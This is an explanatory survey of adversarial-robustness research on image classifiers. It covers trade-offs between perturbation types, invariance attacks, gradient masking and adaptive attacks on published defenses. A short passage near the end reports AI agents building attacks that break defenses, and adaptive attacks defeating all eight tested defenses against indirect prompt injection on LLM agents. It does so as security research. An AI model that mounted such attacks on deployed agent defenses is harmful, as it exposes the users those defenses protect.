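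The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. The defended model scored seven points lower than the undefended model under the worst shift and four points lower under the worst rotation, but it was already twelve points lower on unaltered images. Of the images each model classified correctly when unaltered, the defended model still classified 74% correctly under the worst shift, compared with 71% for the undefended model. Its lower score therefore reflects ordinary mistakes more than a new weakness to shifts. The lower score still matters to anyone deploying the model, but a developer could predict it from the model's accuracy on unaltered images, which was not possible for the MNIST loss.

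Engstrom and colleagues concluded that robustness to pixel noise is largely unrelated to robustness to rotations and shifts. This fits their CIFAR-10 results but understates the relationship on MNIST. Tramèr and Boneh cite the same experiments as evidence that defending against noise can make a model less robust to rotations and shifts. They then proved that this loss is unavoidable for the synthetic data they constructed.

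The defended MNIST model was also less accurate than the undefended one when each image was given a single random rotation and shift. It classified 88.0% of images correctly, compared with 94.2% for the undefended model, so it made about twice as many errors. Searching for the worst rotation and shift for each image widened the gap from 6 points to 25.

### How the search method can reverse the result

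Engstrom and colleagues also tried two weaker searches on the same models. One follows the gradient for 200 steps through the possible angles and shifts. The other tries ten random combinations and keeps the most damaging one.

| Accuracy | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, trained on L-infinity | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, trained on L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 81.2% | 62.7% | 33.2% |
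| Worst of ten random tries | 73.3% | 51.2% | 20.1% | 19.4% |
| Exhaustive search | 26.0% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 6.0% |

The gradient search gives the wrong result on both datasets. It shows a slight benefit on MNIST, where the exhaustive search shows a large loss, and a loss of almost 30 points on CIFAR-10, where the exhaustive search shows a small gain.

Gradient search works poorly for attacks that rotate and shift images because the loss has many separate peaks as the angle and shift vary. On MNIST, the loss also has wide flat stretches where the gradient gives no direction. The search gets stuck more often on some models than on others, so comparing their robustness this way partly measures how well the search worked. Gradient search could also get stuck on later attacks of this kind, such as the differentiable version in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021), which adds scaling and cropping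 and has six adjustable numbers.

The exhaustive search is the most reliable of the three because it found the most errors on every model. It is feasible only because two shifts and an angle describe the whole attack, whereas the possible noise patterns on a photograph are too numerous to enumerate.

### Many attacks at many sizes

An attack reveals little about how models differ if it is so strong that every model's accuracy falls near zero, or so weak that accuracy barely drops. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, therefore tested each attack at several sizes. They trained networks on full-resolution images from 100 of ImageNet's classes, then ran five types of attack (L-infinity, L2, L1, JPEG and elastic) at six or seven sizes each, for a total of 32 attacks. The JPEG attack alters the numbers that the JPEG format uses to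 store an image, and the elastic attack warps the image as if it were printed on rubber. Each attack had to push the image into one particular wrong class, which is harder than causing just any error.

They showed that a badly chosen range of attack strengths can mislead. When they left the weakest elastic attacks out of their own results, training on other perturbation types seemed to give almost no protection against warping, but the full results clearly showed protection.

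Kang and colleagues found that, compared with training against L-infinity changes, training against L2 changes gave slightly lower accuracy under L-infinity attacks and higher accuracy under all the other attacks. Training against larger elastic distortions generally raised accuracy under large elastic attacks but lowered it under every other attack. They concluded that robustness to one perturbation type may sometimes hurt robustness to others.

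The elastic result looks like harm, but the comparison is between stronger and weaker elastic training. Comparing with an undefended model takes figures from the group's next study. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for attacks that a defense's designers did not anticipate. It scores a model $M$ against an attack $A$ at six sizes $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_6$:

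$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

The numerator sums the model's accuracy at each size, and the denominator sums the best accuracy the group achieved at each size by training against attack $A$ itself. A score of 100 means that the model does as well as specialised defenses. The undefended model scored 7.3 against L-infinity attacks, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 4%.

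As elastic training grew stronger, the score against elastic attacks rose from 68 to 81 to 91, while the score against L-infinity attacks fell from 37 to 36 to 31. All three L-infinity scores are far above the undefended model's 7.3, so stronger elastic training reduced the protection against L-infinity attacks but did not make the model more vulnerable to them than an undefended model.

### Broad gains on ImageNet-UA

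ImageNet-UA also provides the best evidence in these experiments that adversarial training helps against attacks it was not built for. The benchmark averages the scores for six attacks: L1, JPEG, elastic, and three that imitate fog, snow and striped visual noise. The attacker optimises the fog or snow to cause errors rather than drawing it at random. In the following results, pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255.

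| Defense | Clean accuracy | Score against L-infinity | Average score against the six unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity training, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity training, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity training, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2 training, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Every adversarially trained model here at least doubled the undefended average. Kang and colleagues wrote that existing defenses "provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks", but they were comparing those defenses with specialised ones, which score above 80 and often above 90 on the attacks they are designed for. A score of 50.7 is poor by that standard, though still a large improvement over having no defense.

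The table also shows that a defense can be too specialised. Raising the L-infinity training limit from 4 to 16 improved the model's score against L-infinity attacks by 17 points but lowered its score against unfamiliar attacks by almost 5. A developer who tested only against L-infinity noise would have chosen the model that did worse on average against unfamiliar attacks, though it still did much better than the undefended model.

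An average over six attacks can hide a loss on one of them. Kang and colleagues report that L2 training brought substantial improvements against every attack except fog. This result doesn't establish that fog attacks became more effective, but the clearest losses in tests with random distortions are also on fog.

Some methods that use no adversarial examples also broadened protection. AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of simple image alterations, raised a standard network's average score from 13.2 to 23.2 and its clean accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%. Among the four such methods in the study, the only one that lowered a score on any attack was adding random noise to patches of the training images, which reduced the score against the snow attack from 11.9 to 10.5. Nearly every network scored about 1.8 against the JPEG attack with or without these methods, so that attack was too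 strong to show whether they helped or hurt.

### Fog, low contrast and other chance distortions

Weather, cheap cameras and file compression degrade images without anyone intending to fool a model. Tests with such distortions differ from deliberate attacks because nobody searches for the most damaging version. The tests are still relevant to security because attackers with simple tools, like those who evaded the phishing detector, can lower an image's contrast without knowing anything about the model.

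In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 networks on a public set of 15 distortions at five levels of severity. One network was undefended, one was adversarially trained, and one was trained on images with random noise added.

| Accuracy | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Trained with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
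| Unaltered images | 96.3% | 87.3% | 93.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| Changed contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 57.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | 79.1% |
| Shot noise (grain) | 67.7% | 82.8% | 92.3% |
| Average of all 15 distortions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 82.9% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on eight of the 15 distortions and reduced it on seven. It also lowered clean accuracy by nine points, and only the loss on fog, at 17 points, was larger. Training with random noise lowered clean accuracy by less than three points, but it lowered accuracy on contrast by 25 points and on fog by 18. Yin and colleagues also found losses from random noise on ImageNet, of about nine points on contrast and about ten on fog.

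It remains uncertain how much adversarial training hurts accuracy when an image's contrast changes. Yin and colleagues measured a loss of five points across all five severity levels, but they also quote an earlier measurement by Ford and colleagues, in which adversarial training cut accuracy on the most severe contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%.

Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on how the results are averaged. Average accuracy rose from 77.3% to 81.0%. But another common measure divides the defended model's errors by the undefended model's errors for each distortion, then averages the ratios. By that measure, the defended model performed about 8% worse. This is largely because its error rate in fog was 27%, nearly three times the undefended model's 10%, and such a large ratio raises the average considerably. For a model that will be used in fog, the fog error rate is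 more relevant than either average.

### Why fog and noise pull in opposite directions

Yin and colleagues explain this pattern in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness across the whole picture (low frequencies) to fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next (high frequencies). Random noise contains far more fine detail than a natural image, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect the low frequencies. A network that learns to ignore fine detail will resist noise, but it has to rely more on the low frequencies that fog disturbs.

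They tested this directly by adding random noise of a fixed L2 size in chosen frequency bands. In the lowest band, the undefended network made less than half as many errors as either of the two defended networks, but the defended networks did far better at high frequencies. To imitate the supposed effect of the defenses, they also put a filter that removes fine detail in front of a network. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 81.9% under fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% under contrast changes, but rose under noise and most kinds of blur.

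Deliberate attacks also shifted toward low frequencies. When Yin and colleagues ran projected gradient descent, the successful perturbations spread across all frequencies on the undefended network but were concentrated in the low ones on the adversarially trained network. This shows where the trained network's remaining weaknesses lie, but it doesn't show that low-frequency attacks had become easier.

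Frequency can't fully explain the results, because training on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog lowered accuracy in the thickest fog from 74.3% to 46.3% instead of raising it. Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies because natural images carry most of their information there.

The losses also seem avoidable. Yin and colleagues trained a network with AutoAugment, a varied set of image alterations, after removing the brightness and contrast changes from the set. The network still outperformed the undefended one on 14 of the 15 distortions, including fog and contrast.

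### Distortions matched for strength

The severity levels in such tests are somewhat arbitrary, so a model's average score can depend on choices such as how thick to make the fog. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) adjusted six kinds of distortion until each lowered an undefended network's accuracy by ten points. They used elastic warping, a dark shape covering part of the image, random noise, wave-like bending, faded colour and blur. They then tested adversarially trained networks on the same distorted images, using five datasets.

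Adversarial training generally made the losses larger and sometimes doubled them, for example when a shape covered part of the picture in a dataset of 200 bird species. Laugros and colleagues had earlier found no difference between adversarially trained and ordinary networks on such distortions. Gulshad and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the fact that their own study matched strengths.

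Gulshad and Smeulders (2021), in *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, repeated the comparison on six datasets and found more mixed results. On the bird dataset and one with 230 classes, adversarial training almost doubled the loss from warping and covering, and almost tripled the loss from random noise and bending. On STL-10, which has ten broad classes, it helped against every distortion. On CIFAR-10, it helped against covering and noise, made no difference to faded colour and nearly doubled the loss from blur. Yin and colleagues' explanation may partly account for this, since a network that ignores fine detail will struggle to tell similar birds apart.

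These figures probably overstate how much the distortions reduced the defended networks' accuracy. Both studies measure losses from the undefended network's clean accuracy, and adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on most of the datasets. If adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by eight points and a distortion then lowered both networks' accuracy by ten, the defended network's total loss would be 18 points and the undefended network's would be ten.

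Differences in the severity of the blur may also explain why studies disagree about whether adversarial training helps against blur on CIFAR-10. Yin and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on blurred images by more than nine points, but their blur had lowered the undefended network's accuracy by about 24 points, so there was more to recover. With a milder blur, the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training can outweigh the benefit.

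Gulshad and Smeulders also tested whether training on chance distortions helps against deliberate attacks. Training on warped or partly covered images recovered some of the accuracy lost to adversarial noise, and on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, training on distorted images could also raise accuracy on clean images. But they had set the adversarial noise to lower an undefended network's accuracy by only ten points. The L-infinity attacks in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments lowered undefended networks' accuracy to zero, and the gain in robustness might disappear under attacks that strong.

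## Changes that people notice and defended models ignore

The attacks compared so far were meant to preserve the correct label, so a model that changed its answer was wrong. In an invariance attack, the attacker changes a picture until people give it a different label, and succeeds if the model keeps its old answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, but an overly robust model still labels it a 3.

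Undefended models have this weakness too. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built pictures of quite different objects for which an undefended ImageNet network gave exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes. They had designed that network to run in reverse, but they also achieved a close match on a standard network. They did not limit the size of the change. Without a limit the attack is trivial, since any 3 that a model misreads as an 8 would count as a successful alteration of an 8. Tramèr and colleagues therefore set a limit, which let them test whether defending a model makes the weakness worse.

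### Why a large radius forces mistakes

Adversarial training and certified defenses both try to keep a model's answer constant within some distance of each image, called the radius. For an image $x$, Tramèr and colleagues define the smallest change that gives it a new label in people's eyes:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert \delta \rVert : \text{people label } x+\delta \text{ as a different class}\}$$

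If the radius is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a model that meets its training goal must give the old label to at least one image that now shows something else. If the radius is smaller, harmless changes just outside it may still fool the model. No radius avoids both problems when some harmless changes are larger than some meaningful ones, as Goodfellow found for MNIST digits. Photographs have the same problem. Pasting a pineapple over a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture changes the picture by an L2 distance of 19, and so does adding random noise that nobody would notice.

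A better measure of distance between images would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding one is as hard as classifying the images. If a measure made every harmless change smaller than every meaningful one, anyone could use it to classify an image perfectly by comparing the image with a single example of each class.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) considers a simple defense in which a digit classifier first turns every pixel fully black or fully white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to one or the other, so noise below 0.5 rarely affects the result. But this step can make a picture that people read as a 4 identical to a picture of a 1, so the classifier can't tell them apart.

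### Making the images

Tramèr and colleagues made one set of images with an L0 attack, which tries to alter as few pixels as possible by any amount. To change an 8, for example, their program went through these steps:

1. Take the training images of all other digits and make copies that are rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, slanted or resized.
2. Find the copy that is closest to the 8 in L0 distance, perhaps a 3.
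3. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than half the brightness range, and group these pixels into clusters.
4. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8. Some combinations leave it an 8, and others add pixels that the 3 doesn't need.
5. Score each candidate with a generative network, which estimates how plausible it is as an image of its class, and use the scores to choose one.

The last three steps halved the number of altered pixels on average. Successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of their 784 pixels.

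The simpler L-infinity version picks a target digit that tends to give convincing results (a 1 always becomes a 7 or a 4) and moves every pixel towards it by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One member of the team also altered 50 test images by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit.

None of these steps uses the models under test, which avoids the problem Carlini and Wagner had with defensive distillation, where they tuned the attack to the defended network.

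### What 40 people saw

Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. All of them agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered images. Tramèr and colleagues counted an altered image as a success if people gave it a new label:

| Attack | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| L0 | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, handmade | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
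| L-infinity 0.4, handmade | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues say they counted an attack as successful when at least 70% of evaluators agreed on the new label, but their L0 counts don't fit that standard. For 100 images, they report 55 that were relabelled, 34 that kept their label and 18 without a consensus, which add up to 107. The 2019 version of the study gives 48 relabelled images instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. The 55 are probably the images whose most common answer was a new label, since the researchers sorted images that way in both versions before testing the models. Some of the "correct" new labels may therefore have had less than 70% agreement.

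### How often the models agreed with people

The next table covers only the automated images that people relabelled. An asterisk marks an attack that uses a kind or size of change the defense was not designed for.

| Agreement with people's new label | L0 (55 images) | L-infinity 0.3 (21 images) | L-infinity 0.4 (37 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| L0 Sparse | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
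| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Trained on L-infinity 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| Trained on L2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

L0 Sparse defends against changes to a few pixels. ABS compares the image with a generative model of each digit, and Binary-ABS does the same after turning each pixel black or white. All six models agreed with people on 99% of unaltered images.

Every defended model did worse than the undefended one on all three attacks. Tramèr and colleagues don't count the cells with asterisks as attacks on the defenses, but a user who switched from the undefended model to the L2-trained one would still see agreement on the L0 images fall from 80% to 27%.

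The percentages come from few images. At an L-infinity limit of 0.3, the undefended model agreed with people on seven images, while the model trained at that limit agreed on none. If the two models were equally good, all seven differences would favour the same model about once in 64 trials, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

The choice of undefended model is a bigger worry, because here it was a ResNet-18, which has a different design from the defended models. The 2019 version used another undefended model as its baseline, which agreed with people on 54% of the L0 images. Two of the five defended models did slightly better than that, with the same 58% and 56% as in the table. On L-infinity images that baseline scored 0%, so no defense could have done worse.

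Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) made a fairer comparison in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* by training the same small network with and without L-infinity noise of 0.3. Adversarial training raised accuracy under noise from 0% to 88.9%, but it lowered agreement with people on Tramèr and colleagues' handmade images from 80.0% to 57.9%. Accuracy on unmodified images fell by less than four points, so ordinary mistakes explain only a small part of the loss.

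### A proof that held while the labels changed

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a certified defense that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019. For 87% of the MNIST test images, the defense guarantees that the model keeps the original label under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On all 100 automated images made within that limit, including those that people had not relabelled, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, its label matched people's 12% of the time.

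The proof correctly guarantees that the model's answer won't change, but the answer should change for most of these images. People relabelled 88% of the handmade images, so a model that never changed its answer would agree with them on 12%.

The certified model's output differed from the original label on only four of the 100 automated images, so it matched people's new labels on at most four of the 37 images they relabelled, or 11%. The undefended ResNet-18 matched them on 51% of those 37. This is a large gap, though the two networks differ in more than the defense.

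### Features that are too robust

It may seem odd that a model can learn to ignore such changes and still score well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with an invented dataset adapted from the one by Tsipras and colleagues. A hidden value $z$ is +1 or −1, and the two features that matter here are:

$$x_1 = \frac{z}{2}, \qquad x_2 = \begin{cases} +z & \text{with probability } \frac{1+1/k}{2} \\ -z & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

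The correct label is always the sign of $x_1$. In the real world, $k$ is high, say 100, and $x_2$ matches the label only 50.5% of the time. Dataset makers remove unusual examples, which the model represents with a $k$ just above 1. If $k$ is 1.02, $x_2$ matches the label 99% of the time.

Suppose developers now demand robustness to L-infinity changes of up to 0.99. An input with $z = +1$ has $x_1 = 0.5$ and usually $x_2 = 1$. An attacker who subtracts 0.6 from $x_1$ makes it negative, which changes the correct label to −1. A classifier that relies on $x_1$ changes its prediction to match, but the benchmark still uses the old label and counts this as an error. The attacker can do this to every input, so this classifier scores 0% even though it is always right. A classifier that relies on $x_2$ scores 99% because no permitted change can reverse the sign of $x_2$, but an attacker can make it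 disagree with the correct label on every input.

Tramèr and colleagues call features like $x_2$ overly robust. A possible example in MNIST is the number of pixels above half brightness. It is a fairly good predictor of whether a digit is an 8 in this dataset, though not in handwriting generally, and noise of 0.4 doesn't destroy it.

If developers know that a feature shouldn't matter, they can vary it at random during training so that the model stops relying on it. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST by rotating and shifting each training image before adding adversarial noise. The resulting models matched human labels more often on the L-infinity 0.4 images, though those trained against large noise still did worse than an undefended model. It was also harder to make them robust to large amounts of noise, as one would expect if part of the earlier models' robustness had come from features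 like $x_2$.

Rauter and colleagues got further by adding invariance attacks to the training data. Ten people labelled 500 of the automated images, and the network trained on these together with adversarial noise. It was 79% accurate under noise, and its labels matched people's on 71% of the handmade images, so agreement with people improved but resistance to noise fell somewhat. Human labels were essential, since an ordinary network retrained with labels from the attack program fell to 7.9% accuracy on clean images.

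### Would a smaller radius solve it?

One objection is that limits of 0.3 and 0.4 are too large for MNIST. If a change within the limit makes people see a different digit, the developers chose the wrong limit, and a smaller one would not require the model to give wrong answers.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this by training networks of the same design at limits from 0 to 0.4. The higher the limit, the less often the network's labels matched people's on the L-infinity images. Even networks trained at limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable than an undefended one. They saw the same trend when they trained networks on L1 changes and tested them on the L0 images. Because the design stayed the same, these results are better evidence of harm than the table of published defenses.

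The images in this test had changes of 0.3 or 0.4, which exceeded the training limit for most of the networks. Resistance to noise hardly extends past that limit. A network trained at 0.2 kept only 6% accuracy under noise of 0.3, but it still tended to ignore meaningful changes beyond its limit. A smaller limit therefore avoids training the model on wrong labels, but can still leave it worse than an undefended model on larger changes.

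### Photographs

The other main objection is that MNIST is a toy dataset. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only image dataset on which models had become robust to large changes, and they expected the problem to appear elsewhere once defenses improved. Later studies confirm that small changes can alter what people see in a photograph, but provide much less evidence that defended models ignore such changes more than undefended models do.

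Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people images altered to fool ImageNet networks, each for a fifth of a second. With an L2 limit of 30, changes calculated on an undefended network hardly affected people's answers, but changes of the same size calculated on an adversarially trained network led them to choose a different class about 90% of the time. Showing the images for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference. A model whose prediction stayed constant within that limit would therefore be wrong about many images.

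But the defended networks were nowhere near that constant. They were trained with an L2 limit of 3, and people were misled as often as a similar network only when the changes were about twice as large. The defended networks were still more sensitive than people along these directions. This test could easily miss cases where the networks are less sensitive than people, though, because an attack that searches for changes a network reacts to won't find the ones it ignores.

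In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested models on CIFAR-10 images attacked within the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255. Their best model, a record at the time, failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified those 2,629 images, and the group judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. For 39% of the 727, most of the human raters chose the same label as the model.

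The model changed its answer in these cases, so they are not successful invariance attacks. But the benchmark counts those changes as errors, so a model could reach a perfect score only by ignoring changes that people see. The 727 may be an undercount, since nobody checked the 7,371 images on which the model kept its answer, and any invariance failures would be among them. The estimate is also weakly supported, because it relies on three raters from the research team.

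The damage to training is easier to see at twice that limit. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) shows a CIFAR-10 frog that looks partly like a deer after a change of 16/255, although standard adversarial training still uses the label "frog". Raising the training limit from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy from 81.1% to 64.9%. For the largest changes, the paper's method replaces the original label with a blend of the model's prediction for the clean image and its prediction for a strongly altered one. The second prediction stands in for human judgment.

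More recent ImageNet models also disagree with people, but it is unclear how much their defenses contribute. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two of four adversarially trained models gave confident but conflicting answers. Sixty people then chose between the two answers. On the pictures designed around it, each model agreed with people about half the time, no better than guessing, while a person's choice matched the majority of other people about 86% of the time. The study included no undefended models, and the pictures weren't small changes to photographs, so it doesn't show that the defenses caused the disagreement. Among 17 other robust models, agreement with people neither rose nor fell with robust accuracy.

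Reznik and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people tended to agree with a defended model over an undefended one. Golan and colleagues used MNIST and CIFAR-10 to make images on which the two models disagreed, then compared the models' answers with people's. They did not limit the size of the change, so their result doesn't contradict the MNIST results above, but it is a reason not to assume that defended models are further from human judgment in general.

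### Networks of links, and text

Researchers don't need human raters when they generate the data themselves and know the best possible answer. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) used such data to test models that classify the nodes of a network partly by their links, for example papers by their citations. An attacker may add or remove a few links. Many nodes have only a few, so these changes can replace a node's whole neighbourhood and make another class more likely to be correct. Every model they assessed kept its old answer beyond that point. Much of what the usual tests had counted as robustness was therefore a failure to respond, and it occurred even in models without a special defense. Letting the models use the known labels of other nodes reduced the problem without making them more vulnerable to ordinary attacks.

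Changing one letter can change the meaning of a text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) trains the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, to resist small spelling changes. An unrestricted attack can turn "bear" into "beer", and training the model to treat the two alike is the same kind of mistake as training it to call a 5 a 3. Stronger training on unrestricted changes made the text half more robust but significantly lowered accuracy on images. Limiting the training attack to changes that mostly preserve meaning kept the gain in robustness and nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy.

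## Attacks designed for a particular defense

The programs that altered handwritten digits in the invariance experiments worked the same way regardless of the target model. A serious attacker would study the model first and build an attack designed for it, called an adaptive attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analyses showed more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective. Researchers rarely count breaking a single defense as a contribution because it has become routine, so papers tend to break eight or ten at once.

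Language models can do some of the work of designing these attacks. Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the paper and code for each defense and asked for adversarial examples that beat it. Their best agent on real research code succeeded 21% of the time, and another succeeded 75% of the time on simplified versions written for teaching. Those agents date from early 2025. Newer ones are much better at programming and would probably succeed more often.

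Designers still often don't test their defenses against attacks tailored to them. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) finds that most evaluations of defenses for AI agents use only fixed attacks. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), attacks tailored to eight such defenses defeated all of them.

### A model that spoils the attack it trains on

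Adversarial training uses the model's own gradient to make its training examples, so the model can lower its training loss by making that gradient misleading. The fast gradient sign method computes

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The attack relies on the slope of the loss at $x$ staying roughly the same over the whole step. Training then lowers the loss at the perturbed input $x'$. This can produce a model whose loss is low for every permitted change to $x$, or one whose loss surface bends sharply near $x$, so that a step along the slope at $x$ ends where the loss is still low. Both do equally well on the training objective.

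In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that an ImageNet network trained on single-step examples had learned the second solution. They attacked this network and an undefended one of the same design on 10,000 images, with an L-infinity limit of 16/256. The gradient attacks in the table below push each image towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

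| Accuracy on ImageNet | Undefended | Trained on single-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| One gradient step | 30.4% | 73.4% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 20.0% | 35.2% |
| Two gradient steps | 13.7% | 41.7% |
| Worst of 20 attacks made on other networks | 48.8% | 59.2% |

The defense raised accuracy by 43 points against the attack used in training, but by only 15 points against an attack that first moved every pixel by half the limit in a random direction and then followed the gradient from there. On the defended network, this attack worked better than taking two gradient steps, so a random first step was more useful than following the gradient at the original image. That gradient was larger on average than the undefended network's, which suggests that the loss surface was jagged rather than flat.

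The attacks made on other networks also suggest gradient masking, which is a likely reason when attacks work better with less information about the network. These attacks used no information about the defended network's gradient, yet they fooled the network more often than the single-step attack that did.

The defended network still did better than the undefended one in every row that reports an attack. The defense helped, though far less than its designers had thought, and these results show no added vulnerability.

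Adding the random step to training doesn't solve the problem. An MNIST network trained that way kept over 90% accuracy against the attack it had seen, but only 18% against projected gradient descent with 20 steps. Tramèr and colleagues instead took some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients can't be distorted by the training. In one version, accuracy under the worst of the 20 outside attacks rose from 59.2% to 66.6%, while accuracy under the single-step attack fell from 73.4% to 56.7%. Testing with the single-step attack alone would therefore have favored the worse defense. Attackers with full access to the network could still fool it about as often as before with a random step or several gradient steps.

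### Pixels that have no effect below a threshold

Training on attacks with many steps makes this trick much harder, but it doesn't rule out masking against other perturbation types. The MNIST network that Tramèr and Boneh trained on L-infinity perturbations had about the same worst-case accuracy under L1 and L2 attacks as an undefended network. Accuracy varied widely across the individual attack methods behind those scores.

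The reason lies in the network's first layer. Nearly all its filters have tiny weights, but a few respond strongly to individual pixels. They compute one of these two functions of a pixel's brightness $x$:

$$\max\big(0,\ \alpha(x - 0.3)\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max\big(0,\ \alpha(x - 0.7)\big)$$

The first function is zero until the brightness passes 0.3 and then rises steeply. Most MNIST pixels are completely black or white, so L-infinity noise of up to 0.3 can't switch the filter on at a black pixel. This robustness to the training noise is real. An L1 or L2 attacker can switch the filter on by brightening one pixel well beyond 0.3, but the filter contributes nothing to the gradient below the threshold, so the gradient doesn't help the attacker find which pixels to brighten.

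Gradient-free attacks avoid the problem because they only look at the label the model returns. Tramèr and Boneh used the following attacks with an L1 limit of 10 and an L2 limit of 2:

| Accuracy on MNIST | Undefended | Trained on L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| L1, gradient-based | 13.0% | 66.9% |
| L1, gradient-free | 72.1% | 15.0% |
| L1, worst of all methods | 12.4% | 12.1% |
| L2, gradient-based | 11.0% | 78.1% |
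| L2, gradient-free | 31.0% | 14.0% |
| L2, worst of all methods | 8.5% | 11.3% |

The defense makes almost no difference against an attacker with full access, who can run both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. Testing with only gradient-based attacks makes it seem to give excellent protection against changes it never trained on, but with only gradient-free attacks, it seems to make the model much more vulnerable.

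The gradient-free rows matter more for an attacker who can only send images and read the labels. The same attack left 72.1% of images correctly classified by the undefended network but only 15.0% by the defended one, so the defense made this attack more effective. This does not establish that the defended network is less secure against all such attackers, because they could also make adversarial examples on a model of their own or find a better gradient-free attack that works as well on the undefended network.

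Masking can also mislead developers who are choosing between defenses. Against gradient-based L2 attacks, a network trained on L-infinity noise kept 78.1% accuracy, and one trained on L2 attacks kept 74.7%. Against all L2 methods together, the L-infinity network kept 11.3% and the L2 network kept 71.8%. Networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks at once also learned the threshold trick, because it lowered the training loss against all three.

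Showing that a defense relies on gradient masking usually removes the evidence that it helped, but does not show that it made the model more vulnerable. That requires comparing the defended and undefended models under strong attacks.

### Defenses that act when the model runs

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, made such comparisons for nine defenses that do extra computation on each input. Some adjust the image before the model classifies it, to try to undo an attack, and others adjust the model itself. The natural baseline for both kinds is the same network with the run-time defense switched off. In several cases that network had already gone through adversarial training, so "undefended" here means without the added defense.

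One of the nine works almost entirely by masking gradients. It changes each image to make the network more confident in the answer it would have given anyway. Apart from rare rounding effects, this can't correct a wrong answer, but it makes the loss nearly flat, so gradient-based attacks get little useful information. Its designers reported 79.2% accuracy under attack. Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the returned labels and measured 66.6%, whether the defense was on or off.

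Four other defenses left an already robust network weaker. All the figures are for CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

| Run-time defense | Reported by its designers | Retested | Same network without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AID-purifier | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| HD | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| SODEF | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Contrastive purification | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |

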